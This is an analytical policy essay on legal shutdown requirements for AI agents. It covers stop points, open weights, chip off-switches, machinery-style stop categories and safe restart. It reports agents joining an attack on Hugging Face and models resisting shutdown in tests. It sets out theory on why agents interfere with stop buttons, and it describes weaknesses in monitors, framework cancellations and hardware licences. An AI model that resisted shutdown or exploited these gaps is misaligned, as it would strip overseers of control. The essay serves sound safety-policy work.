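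Perez finds that none of the forty instruments he surveyed covers the chips, the power supply or the servers on which an agent is deployed. The unadopted British amendment on data centres would have covered them. These stop points matter most when the firm running the agent refuses to act, or when nobody knows which firm that is. Hugging Face, for example, fought off the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

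### Why one halt may not be enough

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to reorder stock, and the agent starts buying far too much. An engineer shuts down the server that runs its program. Several things could keep the buying going:

- **Automatic failover.** Companies often run copies of a program in several regions so that the service survives a breakdown. The software that manages these copies treats the shutdown as a crash. It starts a replacement or sends the work to another region. To stop the agent, the engineer has to set the number of copies to zero everywhere.
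- **Scheduled jobs and other triggers.** A job set for midnight starts the agent again. Six of the 30 agents in the Index could start work when an email arrived or a database changed, with no person involved.
- **Sub-agents.** The agent has given part of its task to other agents, which have their own sessions and perhaps their own keys.
- **Messages already sent.** Suppliers have the orders and will ship the goods. As Perez puts it, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain."
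- **Licensees.** If the fault is in the model and another company runs its own licensed copy, that company's agents may be making the same mistake.

The July break-in involved the sub-agent problem on a much larger scale. A power to stop "the agent" would have been of little use, because about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and some 700 of them joined the attack.

A statute could cover most of this in a sentence or two. It could require the operator to halt the system at every location, disable anything that would restart or replace it without a human decision, and stop every agent the system started. The operator could then have to cancel pending actions where possible and list those it could not cancel. The list matters because halting the system cannot recall an order the supplier has already received, but the retailer can phone the supplier if it knows the order exists.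 The sequence and manner of these steps are a separate problem, because revoking the agent's keys too early might prevent the operator from cancelling anything.

When several firms share a system, each needs its own shutdown duty. Perez's example is Conficker, a computer worm that spread from late 2008. Containing it required antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers, which all worked voluntarily. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". None of Perez's forty instruments provides for a halt at several stop points at once or requires firms that share a deployment to cooperate in such a halt.

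### Weights that anyone can download

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. The copies run without any connection to the developer, and their owners can modify or rename them. No statutory wording can change this, so a legislature has to choose among excluding these copies from the developer's duty, regulating the release of weights, and imposing duties on the firms that host the copies.

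SB 1047 excluded copies outside the developer's control by limiting the shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer". The main argument for this exclusion is that it is unfair to punish a firm for failing to do the impossible. Open models also have uses that closed ones do not. *Chinese Open Source Models* reports that Hugging Face's security team used an open model to analyse and contain the July attack, after leading American models refused to process the attack data because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. This one case illustrates the value of a model that no outside company can restrict, but it doesn't show that every model is safe to publish. The argument against exclusion is that a developer could reduce a burdensome shutdown duty by publishing the model's weights.

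A rule on release would apply at the last moment when the developer still controls every copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, suggests as one possible threshold that a model is too dangerous to publish if its spread would make a worldwide off switch impossible. The case for such a rule is that none of the other options could prevent the problem. The case against it is that regulators would have to judge a model's dangers in advance. They could not undo the release of a model they had wrongly judged safe, and an unnecessary ban would deprive the public of a useful one. A national rule also would not bind foreign developers. An American rule, for example, would not have applied to the developer of the Chinese model that Hugging Face used.

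Hosts are easier to find than individual users. Some run models for paying customers and can stop them as easily as a developer can. Others, such as Hugging Face, distribute the model files. No instrument in Perez's survey is addressed to these distribution sites, and he would let an authority send emergency orders to model-hosting services. Such orders would also cover a stolen copy on a rented server. However, removing a file from a website does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Hosts would also need a way to recognise altered copies under other names, which could be expensive for a small firm.

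A combination is probably best. Developers should not have to stop copies they cannot control, but anyone who runs a large model as a service should have the same shutdown duty as the developer, wherever the weights came from. That would cover much of the large-scale use without regulating hobbyists like firms. A release rule is harder to justify for ordinary models, but for a model that could cause a catastrophe, no other protection against private copies would work with today's hardware.

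### Off-switches in the chips

Chips could in principle stop a model even when the person running it ignored the law. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new AI chip. Every block controls some simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and works as a dead man's switch:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
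2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorising body.
3. If that body approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

The design relies on permission expiring because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is hidden and disconnected from the internet. Using many blocks makes tampering harder, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

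The space needed on the chip is therefore a minor obstacle. The harder requirements are new chips, the cooperation of the leading designers, and a body that everyone trusts with the keys. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests dividing control of the keys among several parties and keeping backups in different places.

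The switch would also be slow. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not disable chips by accident. Unless the authorising body used much shorter licences, a rogue agent could keep running for days after the body decided to stop it. The basic version also halts everything on the chip, though Petrie mentions licences for particular models or tasks as future work.

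A simpler kind of renewable licence would use security features that chips already have. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that need a valid "operating license" to run. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against determined attackers, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure all such chips had it. Petrie has proposed a version in firmware, the software built into a chip. It would be quicker to introduce, but a sophisticated attacker might defeat it by breaking a single point.

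Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way. For export control, 1% may be low enough to make a smuggled chip worthless, but 10,000 such chips could still do as much computing as 100 unrestricted ones, which might be enough to keep an agent running. A shutdown statute that relied on this scheme would therefore have to require that unlicensed chips do no computing at all.

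Ansari's ratings suggest that none of this will be ready soon. He lists embedded off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cites an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, the switches would become widespread between October 2031 and April 2034. Older chips would keep working without the switch.

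Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Whoever could withhold licences would have power over other countries' computing, which many governments would reject. Requiring several governments to agree before chips are disabled would reduce the danger of abuse but make an emergency stop harder. A law that demanded a hardware off-switch today could only mean unplugging the machines. For now, a legislature could fund research on remote disablement or require the feature in future chips.

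### What companies have built and disclosed

OpenAI changed its emergency response after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a better default than letting the activity continue until someone proves it is dangerous. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It is also aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

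A separate system carries out the stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool connected to every inference job in the company's research infrastructure, including the agents that run during training and evaluation. The tool halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the tool itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff take to decide, so if they used the whole review period, output would stop about half an hour after the alert.

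Control Room is still the best evidence that a law could require a fast halt across all of a large developer's research servers. Its wording is also useful, because "every research inference workload" is much more exact than "the system". It halts only model output, so an operator would still have to deal separately with requests already sent to other companies.

MuleSoft's commercial "Agent Kill Switch" works at a different point, by blocking the credentials an agent needs. The company says the order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but any key the agent obtained elsewhere might still work.

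Stop features are less consistent across the wider market. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that can run autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n). Some business platforms only let customers stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which could discourage them from acting on a suspicion about one agent.

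These figures describe what developers had disclosed by the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may have stop controls that were not documented, and some documented controls may not work. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to correct the entries. A law could require each developer to publish which stop points it controls, what keeps running after a halt at each one, and who else has to act. Customers would then know in advance whom to call to stop a system.

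## Applying the three stop categories to AI

A list of stop points specifies where to halt an AI system, but not how abruptly or in what order. An operator could shut down a server halfway through a payment or let the payment finish first. Both are shutdowns in ordinary speech, but they leave the money in different places. Machinery standards address this problem with three stop categories, which differ in when the moving parts lose power. Shutdown requirements for AI systems could use similar definitions.

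*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, applies a robot standard's priority and reset rules to the stop function of AI systems with high safety stakes. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) comes closest to fully mapping the three categories onto AI. It uses all three in a staged shutdown for robots run by AI, and it treats withdrawing a robot's authority as separate from stopping its motors. But its categories still describe motors, and it sets no time limits.

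TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a "hard stop", which immediately ends an agent's connections and revokes its keys, and a "session quarantine", which suspends its work so it can resume later. These resemble categories 0 and 2, but the article has no equivalent of category 1 with a fixed time limit. None of these works defines all three categories for a software-only agent, so the definitions below are a new proposal.

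### What corresponds to power

A machine's motor needs electricity both to run and to do harm. An AI agent needs two separate things, computing power for the model and credentials for the program that acts on the model's outputs. Drafters could treat either one as the equivalent of power to a machine's moving parts, and their choice changes what the law requires.

If a statute defines a stop as the removal of computing power, an operator who shuts down the inference servers has complied, even though the agent's program still has its access keys and can keep acting.

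If the statute instead requires the operator to revoke the model's credentials, the operator can comply while the model keeps running. That does little harm if the model is an agent that can act only through its accounts. Revoking a chatbot's credentials may achieve nothing, because its text still reaches the user and may itself be dangerous.

A law that covers both kinds of system should therefore refer to both kinds of power, computation and the ability to act. "Computation" would mean running or training the model and running the agent's program. "Ability to act" would mean every credential, connection and channel through which the system affects anything outside itself, including the channel that delivers a chatbot's answers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It would apply "immediate shutdown" strictly to the dangerous behaviour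 and let each sector define how physical equipment stops.

| AI category | Ability to act | Computation | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed at once | Removed at once | Nothing runs and no key works; tasks may be half-finished |
| 1 | Limited at once to closing open tasks, then removed | Kept for the wind-down, then removed | Nothing runs, no key works and no task is open |
| 2 | Removed at once | Kept | The model is loaded and its state is intact, but it cannot act |

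An engineer could fairly object that the proposed category 2 differs from a category 2 stop on a machine, which leaves the actuators powered. A literal translation would let the agent keep its access but require it to do nothing. Leaving the power on can be safe for a machine if a monitor cuts it as soon as the shaft moves. But if an agent makes a payment when it is supposed to be stopped, revoking its access afterwards does not bring the money back. The proposed category 2 therefore revokes access as part of the stop, while still serving the original purpose of holding work in place so that it can continue.

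### Category 0: cut everything at once

In an AI category 0 stop, the operator removes the system's ability to act and halts all its computation, without waiting for any task to finish. Revoking an agent's credential should also revoke every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, as in the scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* describes.

The time limit needs to be tied to an event that an inspector can find in a log. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, uses the "commit point", the moment after which a tool can no longer undo its action by itself. For example, an email tool reaches this point when it hands an email over for delivery. The rule could then require that no action by the system pass its commit point more than 60 seconds after the operator receives the order.

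The 60-second limit is only a suggestion, but it is realistic for computation, since OpenAI's research tool halts model output within 35 seconds. The limit could be much shorter where an agent's actions all pass through the operator's own equipment. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports Nvidia's statement that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Canceling keys that work at other companies may take longer.

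The clock should stop at the agent's last action, because the agent's own software may report a stop before it has happened. Khan tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In each, he found a setup in which a tool's action took effect after he had cancelled the run and the framework had reported the cancellation. Usually the tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation did not reach. An operator who relied on the report would have certified a category 0 stop that had not yet happened.

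*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for the program around the model. After the program accepts a stop, it starts no tools and creates no new requests to the model. Checking for a stop once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can start between checks, so the program has to check before every tool start and every request. The rule does not stop a tool that is already running, so the operator still has to block that tool's access from outside.

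Category 0 suits cases where harm is growing by the second or an intruder may control the agent. It can leave tasks half-finished and logs damaged, and it may be unclear how far each task had got.

### Category 1: wind down, then cut

When an AI category 1 stop begins, the operator's software freezes the list of open tasks, withdraws every permission except those needed to close those tasks, and starts a timer. It then finishes or reverses each task. When the list is empty, it cuts access and computation as in category 0.

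Where possible, a conventional program should do the closing work, following choices the designer made in advance. The model may be what has gone wrong, so it should not decide how its own shutdown proceeds.

Reversing a task often means taking a second action to compensate for the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action, if one exists, for each operation that has already taken effect. A refund can compensate for a payment, but no second action can make up for the wrong person reading a confidential email. Some actions also belong together, such as booking a flight and a hotel for the same trip. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that common agent software treats an action as finished once the tool replies,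 so a fault can leave a job partly done. The system it describes records which effects have to settle together. Without such a record, an operator may wrongly believe that the task list is empty.

The time limit should be a fixed number for each type of system, long enough for its slowest ordinary task but no longer than the danger allows. In a precedent from machinery, a category 1 stop on ABB's IRC5 robot controller removes power from the drives after about one second, according to the manual page *Protective stop and emergency stop*. However, some software tasks have no natural limit, such as waiting for a supplier to reply, which may take days. The designer should have such tasks reversed or handed to a person.

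The definition also needs a rule for overruns:

If a category 1 stop has not reached its end state when its time limit expires, it immediately becomes a category 0 stop, without any further decision.

Without this rule, one stuck task could delay the shutdown indefinitely, and an operator who did not want to stop could keep a task open on purpose. The shutdown should also switch to category 0 immediately if the system starts a new task during the wind-down. The timer has to run outside the agent's framework. In one of Khan's tests, the framework CrewAI reported that a task had exceeded its deadline only after the task had finished and taken effect.

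Category 1 suits cases where stopping abruptly is more dangerous than winding down and the open tasks are safe to finish. However, a harmful task may finish during the wind-down. If an intruder has changed the bank details on a company's invoices, for example, finishing the open payments completes the theft, so the software should reverse them or the operator should choose category 0.

The overrun rule needs more preparation where the AI controls equipment that is keeping someone safe. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair first returns the patient to a supported position and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over in time, the robot makes a category 1 or 2 stop. For vehicles, medical devices and industrial controls, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes switching to a verified alternative controller,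 so that the operator can cut off the AI at the deadline while the equipment keeps running. If the patient-moving robot has no such controller, an automatic cut could injure the patient, which is a good reason not to let the AI control the lift.

### Category 2: remove access and keep the state

In an AI category 2 stop, the operator immediately removes the agent's ability to act but leaves the model loaded. The agent's working state, including its instructions, plan and progress on each task, also stays intact. The model produces output only when investigators request it, and that output goes only to them.

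A category 2 stop needs two time limits. Access should end as quickly as in category 0. The hold should expire, perhaps after 24 hours, and somebody must then decide whether to resume or shut down completely. Control Design similarly advises that machine operators should know how long the power will stay on after a category 2 stop.

Category 2 is useful when staff suspect a fault but do not yet understand it. They can examine the agent as it was when they stopped it, and a false alarm is less disruptive because the work can resume. The agent's tasks remain unfinished, though, and it could act again if the operator left a credential active. A monitor should therefore watch for any action the agent takes after the stop and convert the stop to category 0 if it detects one.

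A framework's own pause function may not achieve this. Khan found that in all five frameworks that can pause for human approval, the pause held back one action while others running in parallel went ahead. When he ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, but actions scheduled for later steps did not.

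Machinery standards generally do not accept category 2 as an emergency stop, and a law on AI should probably follow them. Unlike the machine version, the AI version removes the ability to act, which is an argument for allowing it. But operators are least likely to know about every credential during an emergency, and a model that is still running could use one they missed. Category 2 is better as a precaution that staff can use early.

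### An invented example: 400 payment agents

A company runs 400 agents that pay its suppliers. A payment is open when an agent has reserved the money but not yet transferred it. Each agent can have up to three payments open at once, so at most 1,200 can be open across the company. Each agent settles its payments one at a time, taking eight seconds for each. The company orders a stop at the worst moment, when all 1,200 payments have just opened.

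A category 0 stop leaves up to 1,200 payments unresolved. A few may still go through if the system had already sent the final instruction. If staff need five minutes to check each payment with the bank, checking them all will take up to 100 hours.

A category 1 stop with a limit of 30 seconds lets the payments settle:

| Seconds after the order | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
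| 8 | 400 | 800 |
| 16 | 800 | 400 |
| 24 | 1,200 | 0 |

The software then cuts access six seconds before the 30-second limit. If the limit were 20 seconds, every agent's third payment would be only half done, and the overrun rule would leave 400 payments unresolved. Even with the 30-second limit, a bank may not answer. If five agents hang on their second payment as a result, each still has two payments open when the limit expires. The stop then becomes category 0 and leaves ten payments to check instead of 1,200.

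This result depends on the ban on new tasks. If each agent could open a new payment whenever it settled one, the agents would open another 1,200 in those 24 seconds, and as many payments would be open at the end as at the beginning.

A category 2 stop also leaves up to 1,200 payments unresolved, but the agents' saved state shows how far each payment had got. If that cuts checking to one minute per payment, staff need 20 hours instead of 100. But Khan found that when LangGraph resumes after an approval pause, both its Python and JavaScript versions rerun the interrupted step from the beginning, so any action the step completed before the pause happens twice. If these agents worked that way and the bank did not reject duplicates, some suppliers could be paid twice.

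The best choice depends on why the company is stopping the agents. If the payments are correct and the company only needs to take the system offline, category 1 leaves the least work to do afterward. If an intruder has replaced the suppliers' bank details and the average payment is $500, a category 1 stop that finishes everything sends the intruder $600,000. Category 0 prevents nearly all of that loss, which justifies the 100 hours of checking it requires. If staff have noticed odd amounts and do not know the cause, category 2 stops the payments while they investigate.

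### Why the stop must not depend on the model

AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests. Two theories help explain why a system might do this even if no one designed it to.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his six assumptions about how the agent chooses, including that its preferences are consistent (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it favours higher chances of outcomes it prefers, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the last step. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

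Suppose an agent values only the number of invoices it pays. It expects to pay 100 more if nobody stops it and none if somebody does. With a 50% chance of a stop, it can expect to pay 50. If it could reduce that chance to 10% by interfering with the button, it could expect to pay 90. Even if it did not fear shutdown or value its own survival, it would therefore interfere unless doing so reduced its expected total by more than 40 invoices.

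In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) examine how an agent whose rewards are cut off by interruptions during training may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. They prove that some learning methods do not have this problem. Q-learning estimates an action's value on the assumption that the best available action will follow, so an interruption that forces a different action does not lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, interruptions included, but a small change makes it safe too. These proofs are reassuring about training, but they don't cover an agent that works out from its instructions that a stop would prevent it from finishing a task.

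How far Thornley's theorem applies to real systems is debatable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines whether the theorem supports a much stronger claim, which the paper calls "Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty". A language model may not have preferences as consistent as the theorem assumes, and an agent that would prefer to prevent a stop may be unable to, or may lose too much by trying. But a modest chance of resistance is enough reason for someone drafting a law to put the controls outside the model, because those controls also work on a model that is merely broken.

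Designing a model to accept shutdown is worthwhile but not enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires such an agent to switch off safely when told to, neither block nor force a shutdown, and otherwise pursue its goals effectively. According to Perez, the paper proves that no finite penalty can make evading shutdown always unacceptable, so the designer has to rank the stop command above every other goal. Even then, this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

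A statute should therefore require the shutdown itself rather than the model's obedience. *Human Control* (2023) formalizes this distinction by treating the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown, which includes any sub-agents, as separate variables. In practice, the model should be unable to change the channel that carries the stop order, the timer, the list of open tasks, the controls on credentials, or the record of what happened.

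TechTarget recommends a separate control system for the switch, and a locked or limited mode for the agent if it loses contact with that system. The article overstates the risk when it claims that an agent with the option to ignore a stop command will do so, since neither the theory nor the tests show this for every agent. The recommendation is still sound. Khan built such a gate, SoundGate, between an agent's framework and the outside world. It blocked every failure he had measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. It works only if every action must pass through it, so a rule that requires a gate should also prohibit routes around it.

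Category 1 depends most on these controls, because the model may still be running with some working credentials. The operator should withdraw the model's permission to start new tasks before it receives any notice of the stop. Otherwise a model inclined to resist would be warned while it could still start new tasks.

### Where the machinery analogy fails

A saw is in one place, so an inspector can see whether the blade is turning. An AI agent is at a standstill only if it is doing nothing on any server or in any account, and no single instrument can measure that. An operator can show that the agent's known credentials no longer work, but this is weaker evidence of a standstill than a stopped blade.

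Engineers can also use a saw's inertia and brakes to calculate how long it takes to stop. No similar formula gives the time a payment takes to settle, because that depends on another company's software and how busy it is. In practice, the eight seconds in the example would be an estimate from past records, and it could be wrong when a bank's systems are unusually slow, which is another reason for the overrun rule. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can act against the mechanism meant to stop it.

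Unlike a machine, an AI agent may have many copies, so a shutdown order must specify a stop category and list what it covers. One order can also apply different categories to different copies. If 400 copies are running, for example, one with stolen keys might be stopped under category 0 while the other 399 wind down under category 1.

The largest difference is that a halted agent's effects continue elsewhere, whereas a saw stops cutting once it is still. No stop category can solve this, but the law could keep some actions from becoming final so quickly. Perez proposes a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer before settlement. If the bank in the example held each transfer for a minute, the company could make a category 0 stop and still recall the payments that had just left. The delay would also slow every legitimate payment, so Perez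 would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

In some respects, software is easier to stop than a machine. Computation has no inertia, and an operator can save an agent's exact state and examine a copy, which is impossible with a rolling mill. Category 2 may therefore be more useful for AI than in factories.

A shutdown order for a robot should specify one stop category for the AI and another for the motors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot that would fall over in a category 0 stop. Its emergency stop instead brings it to a standing halt and keeps the power on so that it can balance. The paper tentatively compares this to category 1, although a halt that relies on continued power fits the definition of category 2 better. An order to make "a category 0 stop" would be dangerously ambiguous for such a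 robot. Specifying separate categories would let the operator cut off the model while a simpler controller keeps the robot upright.

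## The halted state and the conditions for restart

A halted AI system can still cause harm, because the controls that keep it halted may fail and people may have been depending on its work. A shutdown law therefore has to cover the period after the stop, including how the halt ends.

### Lac-Mégantic

In July 2013 a parked freight train rolled away and killed 47 people in Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, an engineer parked the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train for the night on a slope at Nantes at about 10:50 p.m. on 5 July. Its 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The engineer set the hand brakes on five locomotives and two cars, and shut down every locomotive except the first.

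Hand brakes are mechanical and stay on by themselves, but air brakes need a compressor, which works only while a locomotive is running. Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold a parked train, and a test to confirm that they did. The engineer left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so it showed only that the two kinds of brake together could hold the train. The company's rules required at least nine hand brakes, but the Board concluded that the train needed at least 17 and possibly 26.

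The first locomotive had been smoking throughout the trip, and it caught fire soon after the engineer left. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. After the fire was out, the firefighters and the foreman discussed the train with a traffic controller and left.

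With no locomotive running, the compressor stopped and air leaked out of the brakes. The cars also had automatic brakes that should apply when the pressure drops, but the pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger them. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour on the seven-mile descent and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15. About six million litres of oil escaped and caught fire.

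Much of the regulators' response concerned securing trains that had already stopped. According to Perez, Transport Canada ordered railways to protect unattended cabs from intruders and to remove the reverser, the handle that sets a locomotive's direction. It also banned them from leaving locomotives coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track. The American rail regulator issued a similar order. The Safety Board asked for additional physical defences against runaways and for tougher tank cars.

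The train was safe only while one engine kept running, and nobody at the scene acted on that. A halted AI agent can also depend on a system that has to keep running. Suppose an operator halts an agent by making a gateway program reject its requests, but leaves its credentials valid. If requests pass freely when the gateway is down, an engineer who restarts the gateway for maintenance will release the agent. Revoking the credentials at the firms that issued them is closer to a hand brake, because nothing has to keep running for it to hold.

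A statute could therefore require a halted system to stay halted without power, monitoring or any running program. The operator would have to test each hold with the others released, a test the engineer at Nantes did not do. An AI category 2 stop keeps the model loaded under a monitor, so it only partly meets this requirement, which is another reason to limit how long such a stop may last.

### How a process plant shuts down

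A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, pressurized or still reacting, so operators shut the plant down in a defined sequence instead of just cutting the power.

Perez describes several layers of protection. An alarm alerts an operator when a reading is abnormal. If the reading crosses a set threshold, sensors and a controller close the shutdown valves automatically and bring the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment serve as backup if that fails. Designers commonly design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards the safe state. At Lac-Mégantic, the loss of air had the opposite effect.

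Attackers can also target the automatic layer that performs a stop. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The default towards shutdown protected the plant from a fault nobody had foreseen.

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a US workplace-safety rule, requires employers to have written procedures for emergency shutdown and for starting up again afterwards. The shutdown procedures must state the conditions that require a shutdown and assign the job to "qualified operators". An AI rule could copy these requirements with few changes.

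Under 29 U.S.C. § 662, reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a US court can bar people from a workplace where there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The order cannot exclude anyone needed to remove the danger, to keep a continuous process able to resume, or to end operations "in a safe and orderly manner". The statute does not prescribe a shutdown sequence, but it prevents a court from excluding the staff who know how to carry one out.

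AI orders need the same exception. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied even to the company's own foreign employees. A similar order could lock out engineers the company needs to carry out the shutdown or investigate the fault.

### The minimal risk condition

Rules for self-driving vehicles already define the condition in which a controlled stop ends. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls it the "minimal risk condition" in its standard J3016. This is a stable, stopped condition that a person or the driving system may bring a vehicle to in order to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Florida law requires a fully autonomous vehicle to reach this condition if its driving system fails, and describes it as "a reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop with the hazard lamps on.

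A system in a safe state creates no unacceptable danger, while a minimal risk condition only has to reduce the danger. A car stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway is still at some risk, but less than if it kept driving with failed sensors. The same comparison suits AI, since a hospital that has just lost its AI system is worse off than before, but may be better off than one whose AI is recommending the wrong doses.

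SAE's definition considers only crashes, so a car that stops across the exit of a fire station may satisfy it even though it blocks the fire engines. A definition for AI would have to include the danger to everyone who depends on the system and set a maximum for the danger that remains after the system halts.

Moving to a safer place before stopping can also do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Pulling over would have been sensible if the software's assessment of the collision had been correct. Winding down an AI system can do harm in the same way if the operator has misjudged the fault, so the law should require an immediate stop whenever the operator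 cannot confirm that winding down is safe.

### Hospitals, banks and grids

SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act mention the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but neither requires the infrastructure to be ready for one. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going during an AI shutdown, at a minimum level that each sector's rules would define. For example, a hospital would have to be able to triage patients, and a bank to authorise payments. He finds that existing American continuity rules for these sectors cover emergencies and recovery but do not require the ability to deliver services without AI. The EU AI Act says only that providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans.

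A minimum level needs a duration as well. In a hypothetical emergency department, 24 patients arrive each hour, and staff can assess 30 an hour with an AI system and 18 without it. If the system stops for eight hours, the queue grows by six patients an hour and reaches 48. Clearing it takes another eight hours after the system returns. The department could prevent the queue by calling in enough staff to assess 24 patients an hour, but it would have to arrange that in advance.

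An earlier version of the model is often the easiest fallback, since customers' software can usually call it in the same way. Switching models during a service is already routine. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. But an earlier version may share the fault that caused the shutdown, and an order that covers related models could halt it too. Another company's model is less likely to have the same fault, but a few companies supply most of the models that agents use, and a rival may not have the capacity to take on all of a large provider's customers at once. For the most critical tasks, the fallback should be conventional software or trained staff.

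After an emergency order, the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a notice to users that explains, where practicable, how the order might affect them. Failing to tell people what is happening can itself cause harm. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A useful notice would tell each customer what has stopped, which of its tasks are unfinished and which fallback to use. Companies can write most of it beforehand.

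The bill does not settle who bears the loss. Without a rule, much of it will probably stay with customers, because providers' contracts commonly limit liability for interruptions. The loss can also spread to firms that did nothing wrong. When the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez.

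A reasonable rule would protect a company from claims over a stop it made in good faith, because fear of such claims would delay stops. The company would still be liable for the fault that made the stop necessary. A hospital that lacked a legally required fallback would bear any loss the fallback would have prevented. If an authority ordered a stop without reasonable grounds, public money should cover the damage, although the prospect of paying may make officials hesitate in a real emergency.

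### Whether a shutdown could cause the disaster

In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that a mandatory kill switch would bring "new risks and dangers" to critical infrastructure. They prefer rules on testing, security and resilience.

Shutting down a system can itself be dangerous. The firefighters at Nantes followed instructions when they switched off a burning engine, and the train ran away as a result. Unlike an ordinary outage, shutting down a widely used model could affect every hospital and bank using it at the same moment. That makes the shutdown switch attractive to attackers, as the Saudi malware suggests. Experience with large AI shutdowns offers little reassurance, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only three days after its public release, when few customers can have come to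 rely on it.

A hospital that cannot keep running after a shutdown order also cannot keep running through a long failure at its provider's data centre. Leaving out the switch would not make the hospital less dependent on the system, and it would prevent anyone from stopping a system that was doing worse damage. The risk to critical services is therefore a good reason not to cut them off abruptly when they have no fallback, but a much weaker reason not to have a way to stop the systems they use. The law can address most of this risk by requiring a tested fallback before a critical service begins to rely on an AI system, requiring orders to be authenticated, and limiting each order to the dangerous part of the system.

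Stopping an agent may also come too late to help. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from a country's desalination plants. The plants would take days to recover even after the agent was halted, so the public would need stored water whether or not the switch worked.

### What to preserve, and what to delete

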